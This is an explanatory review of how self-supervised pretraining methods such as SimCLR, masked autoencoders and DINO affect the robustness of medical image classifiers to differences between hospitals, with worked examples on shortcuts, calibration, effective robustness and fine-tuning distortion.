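# Self-supervised pretraining on unlabelled medical images and the robustness of diagnostic image classifiers to distribution shift

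## Why diagnostic classifiers lose accuracy at new hospitals, and how robustness is measured

A diagnostic image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a medical image such as a chest radiograph or a slide of stained tissue and returns a probability for one or more diseases. Developers train it on labelled images, meaning images with a recorded diagnosis, and test it on others that they held back. Its accuracy often drops at a hospital that supplied none of the training images, because the scanners, staining protocols, patients and sometimes the habits of the doctors who write the diagnoses are different. Researchers call any such difference between the training data and the data in use a distribution shift.

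One proposed remedy uses the many images that hospitals store without usable labels. In self-supervised pretraining, developers first train the network on unlabelled images, using a task built from the images themselves, and then on the smaller labelled set. They hope that a network trained on images from many scanners and many kinds of patient will lose less accuracy at a new hospital. Whether it does depends on what causes the loss and how the loss is measured.

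In a well-known 2018 study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest radiographs from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and the Indiana University Network for Patient Care. They trained networks to detect pneumonia and scored them by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random patient with the disease a higher score than a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The network with the best internal result, trained on NIH and Mount Sinai radiographs together, reached 0.931 on held-out radiographs from those two hospitals but 0.815 on the Indiana radiographs. Only 39 of the Indiana radiographs showed pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.745 to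 0.885, but even its upper end is below the internal score.

Much of that drop arose because the starting AUC of 0.931 was inflated. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's radiographs and 1.2% of NIH's, so Mount Sinai contributed more than nine in ten of the pneumonia cases in the pooled data, and NIH about eight in ten of the radiographs without pneumonia. In a random pair of one patient with pneumonia and one without, the first therefore usually came from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH. Ranking cases only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861. The network's AUC within each hospital was much lower than 0.931, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH. Its AUC of 0.815 in Indiana was higher than both.

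A network can use the difference in pneumonia rates only if it can tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do this, and it correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH test radiographs and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. Some of the clues were crude, such as the metal token that technicians place in a corner of the image to mark left or right. But when the researchers divided NIH radiographs into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Information of this kind is a hospital signature. It becomes a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to medicine.

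Zech and colleagues then tested the shortcut directly by varying how much the pneumonia rate differed between the two hospitals. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate the same. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the internal AUC was 0.739 and the Indiana AUC was 0.732. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. The Indiana figures again have wide intervals. Still, this is better evidence than the headline drop, because the hospitals and the number of patients stayed the same and the internal score rose as the external one fell. The networks trained at a single hospital also lost accuracy at the other one. The NIH network's AUC fell from 0.750 to 0.695 at Mount Sinai, and the Mount Sinai network's fell from 0.802 to 0.717 at NIH. Neither lost a statistically detectable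 amount in Indiana.

Later results are more mixed. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained the same type of network on NIH radiographs and averaged its AUC over several findings. The average fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 at two hospitals in Hanoi, probably because five radiologists had agreed on the Hanoi labels, while software had extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Performance still usually falls on external data. A systematic review by Alice Yu, Bahram Mohajer and John Eng covered 86 radiology algorithms, and according to AuntMinnie's *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, more than 80% of them did worse on external data, 24% substantially so. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review with nearly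 the same figure, in which a substantial loss means more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### What differs between hospitals

In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) sort the differences between hospitals by where they enter the data. *Z* is the patient's actual anatomy, *X* is the image of it, and *Y* is the label.

In acquisition shift, *P(X | Z)* changes, so the same body produces a different image. Castro and colleagues give the example of a model developed on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla MRI scanner and then used in a clinic with conventional 1.5-tesla machines.

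In population shift, *P(Z)* changes because the patients differ from those in the training data. Sanchez, Voisey and colleagues (2022), in *Causal machine learning for healthcare and precision medicine*, trained a network to recognise Alzheimer's disease in brain MRI and found that it performed worst on healthy people aged 80 to 90. Ageing shrinks the brain much as the disease does. A clinic whose patients are older than those in the training data should therefore expect more false positives, even if it uses an identical scanner.

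Disease prevalence, *P(Y)*, can differ between hospitals even when the disease looks the same on images. For example, the prevalence of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai and 1.2% at NIH. Suppose a shadow on a radiograph is ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in patients without it. By Bayes' rule, seeing the shadow multiplies the odds of pneumonia by ten, which raises the probability to about 84% at Mount Sinai but only about 11% at NIH. A network that has learned Mount Sinai's prevalence will therefore give probabilities that are far too high at NIH, even though it reads the shadow correctly at both hospitals.

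Labels can also change between sites, so that the same image would get a different diagnosis at each one and *P(Y | X)* differs. The software that labelled Mount Sinai's radiographs counted a case as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than those used at NIH or Indiana. Improving the network cannot fix this mismatch, because its answers are scored against a different definition. Fixing it requires relabelling the images or reconciling the definitions.

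Two hospitals usually differ in all of these ways at once. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 63 years old and NIH's 47, and most of Mount Sinai's radiographs were taken with portable machines at the bedsides of people too ill to move. A single drop in AUC does not show how much each difference contributed. *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) warns that the difference in scores on its external test reflects selection and labelling as well as the hospital, because the organisers selected NIH radiographs by their reports and had radiologists confirm the findings. Some study designs hold one factor constant. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026) compares two dental clinics with identical X-ray hardware, so a drop in performance between them points to the patients rather than the device.

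Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, measured the effect of changing scanners on seven public datasets, four of CT, two of MRI and one of chest X-rays. They split each dataset by scanner manufacturer, trained a network on one manufacturer's images and tested it on held-out images from the same manufacturer and from others, repeating this with ten random seeds. A change of scanner lowered the AUC by an average of 0.02 for CT, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.097 for MRI. They suggest that machine settings explain why the drop differs between types of imaging. Echo time, repetition time and flip angle all alter the contrast between tissues in an MRI scan and vary from site to site, whereas CT settings are much more standardised.

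These averages hide large differences between comparisons. For networks trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines, AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about chance, on scans from other makers. For networks trained on other makers' scans, it fell only from 0.692 to 0.657 on Siemens images. Without the Siemens-trained result, the average loss for MRI would be about 0.03, close to that for CT. The X-ray figure is based on one Brazilian hospital, where the loss was 0.018 in one direction and 0.116 in the other. In three of the thirteen comparisons, AUC rose slightly. The loss therefore varies by type of imaging, but at least as much by task and direction, and the ranking of the three types is tentative.

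Splitting by manufacturer does not completely isolate acquisition shift either. Zech and colleagues found that Mount Sinai's wards used Konica Minolta devices and its emergency department used Fujifilm ones. Pneumonia was present in 41.1% of the portable radiographs from the wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. When different scanners are used for different groups of patients, comparing scanners also compares patients. Even a classifier trained and used at a single hospital can then learn to use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting disease.

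### Where pretraining comes in

To build a diagnostic classifier, developers first pretrain an encoder on a large collection of images. The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Pretraining is domain-specific if the images are of the kind to be diagnosed, such as chest radiographs, and general-purpose if they are everyday photographs, with or without labels. Zech and colleagues used general-purpose pretraining on ImageNet, a public collection of labelled photographs. Developers now also release very large encoders, called foundation models, that others can reuse for many tasks.

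The second step is fine-tuning, in which developers continue to train the encoder, together with a new output layer, on labelled images for one diagnostic task. A linear probe is an alternative that takes less computation because it leaves the encoder unchanged and fits only a simple classifier to the embeddings. In the third step, the classifier processes new patients' images, which have no labels to check its output against.

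An internal test uses images from the same source as the labelled training images, and an external test uses images from a different source. However, the unlabelled images used for pretraining may closely resemble those from the external hospital, or even come from it, in which case the test is external only with respect to the labelled images. A fair comparison of two pretrained networks therefore requires knowing where each network's unlabelled images came from.

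### The measures

AUC depends only on the order in which a model ranks patients. In symbols,

AUC = *P*( *s*(*X*₊) > *s*(*X*₋) ),

where *s* is the model's score, *X*₊ a random image with the disease and *X*₋ a random image without it; ties count as half. Since each comparison pairs one sick patient with one healthy patient, it does not matter how many there are of each. *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs* (2026) relies on AUC for this reason to compare datasets with different proportions of disease. The pneumonia case marks the limit of the argument. It holds for a change of prevalence within one source of images, and fails when a test set pools sources whose prevalences differ. AUC also takes no account of the threshold above which a hospital treats a score as a positive result, and a fixed threshold can fail at a new site while the ranking holds up.

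The external score is the AUC, or whatever measure a study uses, on the external test. The generalisation gap is the internal score minus the external score:

*gap* = *S*_int − *S*_ext.

A positive gap means that the classifier performs worse on external data than on internal data. The glaucoma study trains on each of three datasets in turn, which gives three internal scores and six external ones, and subtracts the external average from the internal average. The Hanoi result of Chapagai and colleagues is a negative gap. The gap depends on the two test sets as well as the model, so if the internal labels are noisy and the external ones are clean, it shrinks or changes sign even though the model is no more robust.

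A classifier's average score across a hospital can hide poor performance on one group of patients, so researchers also use the worst-subgroup score. *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness in medical imaging, computes the AUC separately for groups defined by characteristics such as age or sex, then reports the lowest AUC and the gap between the highest and lowest.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of all the patients to whom a well-calibrated model gives a 20% probability of pneumonia, about one in five has it. AUC does not measure calibration, because halving every probability leaves the order of patients unchanged. Zech and colleagues plotted calibration for each pair of hospitals, where a slope of 1 would be ideal. The slope was 0.047 when the Mount Sinai network was tested on NIH radiographs, and 10.4 when the NIH network was tested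 on Mount Sinai radiographs, the comparison where it was furthest from ideal. The corresponding AUCs were 0.717 and 0.695, so both networks could still rank patients to some extent even though their probabilities were wrong by an order of magnitude. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts (2023)* treats recalibration as a necessary step whenever prevalence changes.

### Two meanings of "more robust"

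A classifier may be called more robust because it loses less accuracy at a new hospital or because it performs better there, and these two measures can rank models differently. In a hypothetical example, model A's AUC falls from 0.90 at the hospital where it was trained to 0.80 at a new one, while model B's falls from 0.94 to 0.83. Model A has the smaller generalisation gap (0.10 versus 0.11), but model B ranks patients better at the new hospital, which should choose B if AUC is what matters there. A claim that pretraining "improves robustness" therefore means little unless readers know which measure it refers to.

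Judging models only by the gap between internal and external performance can favour bad ones, since a model that guesses at random has no gap. *Diagnostic Performance of Universal-Learning Ultrasound AI Across Multiple Organs and Tasks* (2025) reports a similar case from a competition, where one task was to distinguish four molecular subtypes of breast cancer in ultrasound images. The entry with the best internal AUC, 0.612, dropped to 0.474 at an unseen institution. The paper rates another entry as the most robust because it lost only 0.017, but that entry started below 0.612 and had little room to fall before reaching chance level. Among the pneumonia networks, the one trained on two hospitals had the largest gap, 0.116, but also the highest AUC in Indiana. It scored 0.815, against 0.756 and 0.725 for the single-hospital networks, though with so few cases the order is uncertain.

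Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, met the same conflict in classifiers of everyday photographs. Their answer was to ask how well a model does under shift *given* how good it was to begin with. They fitted a curve *β* to ordinary models, which gives the external score to expect from any internal score, and defined effective robustness as the excess over that expectation:

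*ρ*(*f*) = *S*_ext(*f*) − *β*( *S*_int(*f*) ).

The curve usually becomes a straight line after a logit transformation, logit *β*(*x*) = *w* · logit(*x*) + *b*, where logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*)). Taori and colleagues used accuracy, but the same method works for AUC. If ordinary models in the invented example follow a line with *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2, the figures are as follows.

| | Internal AUC | External AUC | Gap | Expected external AUC | Effective robustness |
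|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.786 | +0.014 |
| Model B | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.829 | +0.001 |

Model B performs as well at the new hospital as its internal score predicts, while model A does slightly better than predicted but is still the worse choice. To account for such cases, Taori and colleagues added relative robustness, the change in external score that an intervention produces. They want a useful intervention to raise both relative and effective robustness. Pretraining does so if the classifier's external score is higher than it would be without pretraining, and by more than the internal improvement would predict.

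Effective robustness is reliable only when the line it is measured against predicts external accuracy well. For many collections of photographs, it does. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models and found that internal accuracy often accounted for over 98% of the variation in external accuracy. One exception was a set of breast cancer tissue slides from several hospitals, where models with 95% internal accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at a hospital outside the training set. On the same slides, *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports classifiers that gained external accuracy by giving up some internal accuracy. Chest radiographs fall in between. Across 44 models trained or probed on NIH data, Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, found correlations of 0.79 to 0.83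 between internal and external AUC on a transformed scale, which leaves roughly a third of the variation unexplained. With that much scatter, model A's excess of 0.014 could easily be noise.

Pretrained networks are also hard to compare because they were trained on different data. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, another collection of photographs. The YFCC models appeared more robust when the internal test came from ImageNet, and the ImageNet models appeared more robust when it came from YFCC. This happens because a model does poorly on an internal test that is unlike its training data, so the line predicts a poor external score, which the model then exceeds. Shi and colleagues instead predicted external scores from both internal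 scores at once, and most of the apparent advantage disappeared. Fine-tuning on the same labelled radiographs should reduce the problem for medical encoders, but a difference in effective robustness between an encoder pretrained on radiographs and one pretrained on photographs may still partly reflect the choice of internal test.

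## How self-supervised pretraining works and what theory predicts under shift

A network learns by adjusting its weights to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its output is from a target. In ordinary training the target is the recorded diagnosis, while in self-supervised pretraining a program computes the target from the image alone, for example by covering up a region and using its contents. The choice of target affects which properties of an image the embedding captures, including any traces of the scanner or the stain.

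### Contrastive learning

In contrastive learning, the task is to match two altered copies of the same image. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a widely used version called SimCLR. One training step runs as follows:

1. A program takes a batch of *N* images and makes two copies of each, called views. It crops each view at random, resizes it, distorts its colours and blurs it. Researchers call these random changes augmentations.
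2. The encoder turns each of the 2*N* views into an embedding. A small extra network, the projection head, turns the embedding into a shorter list of numbers, *z*.
3. For each view, the loss measures how well *z* singles out the other view of the same image from the rest of the batch.
4. The training algorithm adjusts both networks to reduce the loss.

After pretraining, developers discard the projection head and keep the encoder. For a view *i* whose partner is *j*, the loss is

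ℓ(*i*, *j*) = −ln [ exp( sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ) / *τ* ) / Σₖ exp( sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ₖ) / *τ* ) ],

where the sum runs over all 2*N* views except *i* itself. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The temperature *τ* sets how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. At *τ* = 0.1, for instance, raising a similarity by 0.1 multiplies its term by about 2.7. The loss approaches zero only when *z*ᵢ is much closer to its partner than to any other view. Chen and colleagues usually trained with *N* = 4,096, so each view had one partner and 8,190 wrong candidates.

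This loss trains the encoder to ignore whatever differs between two views of an image, such as position, size, tint and sharpness, and to keep whatever the two views share and other images lack. Nothing in the formula refers to disease. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (Azizi, Culp and colleagues, 2022) applied the same loss to unlabelled medical images.

If the views differ only in cropping, the encoder can match them without learning much about what the image shows. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, and Chen and colleagues found that a histogram of pixel intensities was enough to tell images apart. Distorting the colours of each view separately removes this clue. When they raised the distortion from one-eighth to full strength, the accuracy of a linear probe on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%. The accuracy of a network trained with labels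 fell from 77.0% to 75.7% under the same change, so the benefit is specific to the matching task. *Self-supervised visual learning from interactions with objects* (2024) reports that a contrastive method lost substantial accuracy when both views received the same colour change, which leaves colour as a clue.

The same reasoning applies to tissue slides. If a laboratory stains its slides heavily, every crop is dark, so cropping cannot train an encoder to ignore the stain. Changing the colour of each crop independently can train it to do so, at least for the range of colours the changes cover. In greyscale radiographs, brightness and contrast are the equivalent of stain colour.

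### Masked image reconstruction

He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, trained the network on a different task, filling in missing parts of an image. A program divides the image into square patches and hides a random 75% of them. The encoder processes only the visible patches. A second network, the decoder, receives the encoder's output and placeholders for the hidden patches, and predicts the hidden patches' pixels. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true pixel values, computed only on the hidden patches. Developers discard the decoder after pretraining.

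The high proportion of missing patches matters because neighbouring patches are alike. If only a few were missing, the network could fill them in by extending nearby lines and textures. With three quarters missing, it needs to represent larger structures, such as the outline of a heart or the arrangement of glands.

This objective trains the encoder to keep anything in the visible patches that helps predict the hidden ones, including anatomy but also stain colour and exposure, which affect every patch. The encoder can drop detail that cannot be predicted from the visible patches, such as random speckle, because under squared error the best guess for it is its average. Adding colour changes during training does not stop the encoder from keeping colour, because the program changes the colours before it hides the patches, so the network must reproduce the altered colours.

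The results of He and colleagues fit this account. A linear probe on ImageNet reached 73.5% accuracy with random cropping and no colour changes, 71.9% with both, and 65.7% with neither. The paper also cites earlier results in which using cropping alone cut SimCLR's accuracy by 28%. One variant of the method, which predicts pixel values after subtracting each patch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, did slightly better, at 73.9%. On medical images, this normalisation would remove much of the overall brightness and contrast from the target, though the encoder would still receive them as input.

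Linear probes can also underestimate how useful masked encoders are. When He and colleagues fine-tuned only the last of the encoder's 24 blocks, accuracy rose from 73.5% to 81.0%, so the embedding held useful information that a linear classifier could not extract.

### Self-distillation

Caron, Touvron and colleagues (2021), in *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, introduced DINO, which trains one network to match another. The two networks, called the student and the teacher, have the same design but different weights. From each image, a program makes two large crops and several small ones, and also changes their colours and blurs them. The teacher receives only the large crops, and the student receives all of them. Each network produces *K* scores, which a formula turns into probabilities over *K* categories that have no names or predefined meaning. The loss is

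*L* = Σ *H*( *P*ₜ(*x*), *P*ₛ(*x*′) ),  with *H*(*a*, *b*) = −Σ *a* ln *b*,

where *P*ₜ and *P*ₛ are the teacher's and student's probabilities, *x* is a large crop and *x*′ is any other crop of the same image. *H*, the cross-entropy, is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Training uses the loss to update only the student. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing average of the student's: after each step, *θ*ₜ becomes *mθ*ₜ + (1 − *m*)*θ*ₛ, with *m* rising from 0.996 to 1 during training. DINO does not compare an image with wrong candidates, so the student could match the teacher even if both gave every image the same output. Two adjustments to the teacher's scores prevent this. Subtracting the scores' running average stops one category from dominating, and dividing by a low temperature stops the probabilities from becoming uniform.

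DINO trains the encoder to keep what a small part of an image reveals about the whole, and to ignore the crop's position and size and any changes in colour and sharpness. Caron and colleagues found that the trained networks represented the layout of a scene and the boundaries of objects. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) reports that outlines taken from a DINO network scored 45.9 for overlap with the correct outlines, against 27.3 for a network trained with labels on the same images.

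A later version, DINOv2, combines this with masking. *Two Global Crops Suffice* (2026) describes how DINOv2 hides some image patches from the student and trains it to match the teacher's features at those positions. Unlike raw pixels, these features need not include the missing patch's exact colour.

### Choosing augmentations for medical images

Choosing augmentations for SimCLR and DINO means deciding which differences between images are irrelevant to diagnosis. *StainNet* (2025), which uses DINO on tissue slides with special stains, applies colour changes with 80% probability and converts views to greyscale with 20% probability. *Towards Cellular-Scale Interpretability in Pathology Foundation Models for Biomarker Assessment* (2025) targets acquisition shift more directly. It describes pretraining on about 84 million patches from 84,968 slides, with random shifts in lightness, hue and saturation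 meant to make the encoder robust to staining differences between hospitals.

However, colour changes cover only part of acquisition shift, because they do not imitate a scanner's sharpening filter, noise or file compression. They can also remove useful information. In immunohistochemistry, one of the techniques StainNet covers, a coloured stain marks the protein the pathologist is looking for, so an encoder that ignored colour completely would be of little use.

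### When a classifier should carry over to another hospital

*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) showed that contrastive pretraining can help a classifier trained on labelled images from one source work on images from another, even if the embeddings from the two sources remain easy to tell apart. An encoder therefore doesn't have to ignore which hospital an image came from for the classifier to work elsewhere. The theory assumes that the unlabelled images come from both sources.

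It starts from the fact that augmentation can blur the line between kinds of image. A tight crop of a radiograph showing pneumonia may contain only clear lung, so it could equally have come from a healthy patient at the same hospital. A change in contrast may make the radiograph look as if it came from another hospital. Shen and colleagues describe how often this happens with four probabilities. Each is the chance that two views of one image look like images of two given kinds:

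- *ρ*, the same diagnosis and the same hospital
- *α*, the same diagnosis but different hospitals
- *β*, different diagnoses but the same hospital
- *γ*, different diagnoses and different hospitals

The condition for a classifier to carry over is

*ρ* > max(*α*, *β*) and min(*α*, *β*) > *γ*.

In words, augmentation should most often preserve both diagnosis and hospital, and should change one of them more often than both.

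Shen and colleagues illustrate the condition with sketches and photographs of clocks and butterflies. The same mathematics applies to two hospitals, A and B, and two diagnoses, pneumonia and healthy, which make four kinds of image. Pretraining finds patterns that divide the four kinds into two pairs, and there are three such patterns. One separates the hospitals, with strength *ρ* + *β* − *α* − *γ*. Another separates the diagnoses, with strength *ρ* + *α* − *β* − *γ*. The third, a mixed pattern, groups pneumonia images from A with healthy images from B, with strength *ρ* + *γ* − *α* − *β*. If the embedding has room for two patterns, it keeps the two strongest. The table gives two invented cases, with the probabilities scaled to add up to 1.

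| | Condition met | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|
| *ρ*, neither differs | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *α*, only the hospital differs | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| *β*, only the diagnosis differs | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| *γ*, both differ | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Strength of hospital pattern | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Strength of diagnosis pattern | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Strength of mixed pattern | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Errors at B after training on labels from A | 0% | 100% |

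When the condition holds, the embedding keeps the hospital pattern and the diagnosis pattern as separate directions. All labelled images come from hospital A, so they have the same value along the hospital direction, and it cannot help the classifier separate sick from healthy. The classifier therefore uses the diagnosis direction, which works equally well at B. When *α* is smaller than *γ*, the embedding keeps the mixed pattern. This pattern separates pneumonia from healthy perfectly at A, but it is reversed at B, so every diagnosis there is wrong. This could happen if B's machines gave healthy lungs a haze resembling pneumonia at A.

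Shen and colleagues prove a more general version for many images with random links between them. The bound on the classifier's error shrinks as the number of images grows and as the gap between *γ* and the smaller of *α* and *β* widens. They also prove that a simple classifier can still identify the source of each image.

To test the theory, they trained networks to tell apart augmented images of two kinds, and estimated the probabilities from how often the networks mistook one kind for the other. Across 12 pairs of image styles, the ratios *α*/*γ* and *β*/*γ* explained 78% of the variation in accuracy on the new style, after adjusting for how hard each style was. *α*/*γ* mattered much more than *β*/*γ*. Twelve pairs are few for fitting a curve, but an intervention also supports the theory. Removing the unlabelled images that best linked two sources lowered accuracy by 4 to 16 percentage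 points compared with removing random ones.

*Connect Later* (Qu and Xie, 2024) made the same estimates on real hospital data, using Camelyon17, a collection of lymph node slides for tumour detection. The labelled slides came from three hospitals and the external test slides from two others. The estimates were 0.160 for *α*, 0.198 for *β* and 0.152 for *γ*, so *α* and *β* both exceeded *γ*, as the theory requires. Contrastive pretraining raised external accuracy from 65.2% to 91.4% and internal accuracy from 89.3% to 92.3%, reducing the generalisation gap from 24.1 points to 0.9. On wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, *β* was 0.071 and *γ* was 0.076, so the condition was not met, and pretraining barely changed the external score, from 30.4 to 31.2.

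Both results agree with the theory, but only by small margins. On the slides, *α* exceeded *γ* by only 0.008, and two datasets are too few to show that the condition explains the difference between them. The setting also allows pretraining on unlabelled images from the target hospitals, which a developer may not have.

### Why hospital traces survive pretraining

The same theory explains why an encoder may learn the hospital better than the disease. The hospital pattern is stronger than the diagnosis pattern when *β* is larger than *α*, meaning that augmentation changes the apparent diagnosis more easily than the apparent hospital. This is plausible for medical images, since a crop can easily leave out a small tumour but will always include a stain that covers the whole slide. In Qu and Xie's estimates for Camelyon17, *β* is larger than *α*, so the slides favour a strong hospital signature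 even though they also satisfy the condition for transfer.

Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Views Can Be Deceiving*, use this to argue against relying on pretraining. They studied photographs in which an irrelevant feature usually appears with a class, such as water behind most waterbirds. On all four datasets where they measured it, augmentation changed the class more often than it changed the irrelevant feature. They argue that a linear classifier trained on the resulting embeddings will rely on the irrelevant feature even if every combination of class and feature is equally common.

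That conclusion is too strong for the four-image example. The diagnosis direction still separates sick from healthy at both hospitals, so a classifier trained on balanced labels does not need the hospital direction. The risk that it relies on the hospital direction is greater when labels are unbalanced or few, because training usually penalises large weights, and a strong pattern separates the images with smaller weights than a weak one.

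Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, point out that self-supervised learning on tissue slides rewards any structure that recurs in the data, including traces of staining and scanning. The 20 pathology encoders they tested strongly encode the hospital. This reward can be large in SimCLR, where random guessing among 8,191 candidates gives a loss of ln 8,191, or about 9.0. If the batch came in equal parts from ten hospitals, an encoder that captured only the hospital could rule out nine tenths of the candidates and reduce the loss to about 6.7, without representing any tissue. Augmentation removes this reward only if it disguises the hospital. Sampling each batch from a single hospital would also remove it, because the trace would no longer distinguish between candidates.

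### How fine-tuning can distort pretrained features

Fine-tuning can make a good encoder perform worse on images from a new hospital. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) traces this to uneven changes in the encoder. Fine-tuning changes how the encoder responds to the kinds of variation present in the labelled images. In the paper's simplified linear model, it leaves the response to other kinds of variation unchanged, so the two responses become inconsistent.

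In a small example of this effect, an image has two measurements, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the correct disease score is *x*₁ + *x*₂. At the training hospital *x*₂ is always zero, but at a new hospital it varies. The model's score is *v*(*b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂), where *b*₁ and *b*₂ belong to the encoder and *v* to the classifier on top. Suppose pretraining has correctly given both measurements equal weight, *b*₁ = *b*₂ = 0.71.

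A linear probe changes only *v*, which settles at 1.41. Both measurements then have a weight of 1, and the score is correct at both hospitals. Fine-tuning from *v* = 0 changes *v* and *b*₁ together, and stops at *v* = 0.88 and *b*₁ = 1.13. Their product is 1, so the score is correct at the training hospital. But *b*₂ stays at 0.71, because *x*₂ was zero in every labelled image and had no effect on the loss. The weight on *x*₂ is therefore 0.88 × 0.71 = 0.62 instead of 1, and the new hospital's scores are wrong.

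The remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose is to train a linear probe first and then fine-tune from there. In the example, the probe already fits the labelled images, so fine-tuning has nothing to correct and leaves the encoder alone. They compared the three approaches on photographs and satellite images, with these average accuracies:

| | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
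| Linear probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The linear probe's advantage depends on a good encoder and a large shift. It was more accurate than fine-tuning on eight of the ten external tests, and the two exceptions were those designed to resemble the training data most closely. Fine-tuning could also do better on external data when the encoder was of lower quality. The evidence for the explanation is weaker than the evidence for the difference in accuracy. In one set of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the embeddings of internal images by an average of 0.0188 and those of external images by 0.0167. Internal images moved more, as predicted, but the difference is far smaller than in the linear model, where fine-tuning does not change how some external variation is embedded at all.

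### Extrapolation and biased labels

Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, distinguish two reasons why a classifier can fail on new data. The first is that the new images contain something absent from the labelled set, such as an unfamiliar stain, so the classifier has to extrapolate. The second is that the labelled set is biased, so the classifier has learned a shortcut that no longer works, even though the set included every kind of image in the new data. They argue that pretraining can help with extrapolation but does not remove the bias.

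Their mathematical argument concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input by a weight. They prove that training ends with the weights

*ŵ* = *w*\* + *w*⊥.

The first part, *w*\*, depends only on the labelled data. The second, *w*⊥, is the part of the starting weights that lies in directions in which the labelled data do not vary. Pretraining supplies the starting weights, so it can affect how the classifier responds to variation that is absent from the labelled data. It does not affect the response to variation that the labelled data already contain, because the labels determine that response.

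Suppose a labelled set contains 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy patients. Hospital A contributed 90% of the diseased patients and 10% of the healthy ones, and hospital B contributed the rest. At both hospitals, a genuine sign of the disease is visible in 80% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones. A classifier that fits these labels as well as possible will give the following probabilities of disease.

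| Patient | Diseased | Healthy | Predicted probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, sign visible | 720 | 20 | 97% |
| Hospital A, no sign | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Hospital B, sign visible | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Hospital B, no sign | 20 | 720 | 3% |

With a threshold of 50%, the classifier calls everyone at A diseased and everyone at B healthy, regardless of the sign. On an internal test, its accuracy is 90% and its AUC is 0.95. If half of each hospital's future patients have the disease, its accuracy falls to 50% and its AUC across both hospitals falls to 0.65. For those patients, a classifier that used only the sign would have an accuracy of 80% and an AUC of 0.80. The classifier does not have to extrapolate, since the labelled set contains all four kinds of patient. A better starting point for training does not help, because the probabilities in the table are already correct for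 the labelled data.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the distinction by altering photographs, and two of their changes resemble differences in staining. In one, they added a tint that was associated with particular classes in training but not in the test. Pretrained networks had almost no effective robustness to this change. In the other, the test images had a tint that was absent from training, and pretrained networks had substantial effective robustness. Pretraining also gave no benefit when the frequency of each class changed, but it helped when the images were turned upside down. The networks had been pretrained on labelled photographs or captioned images, so applying these results to encoders pretrained on unlabelled medical images is an extrapolation.

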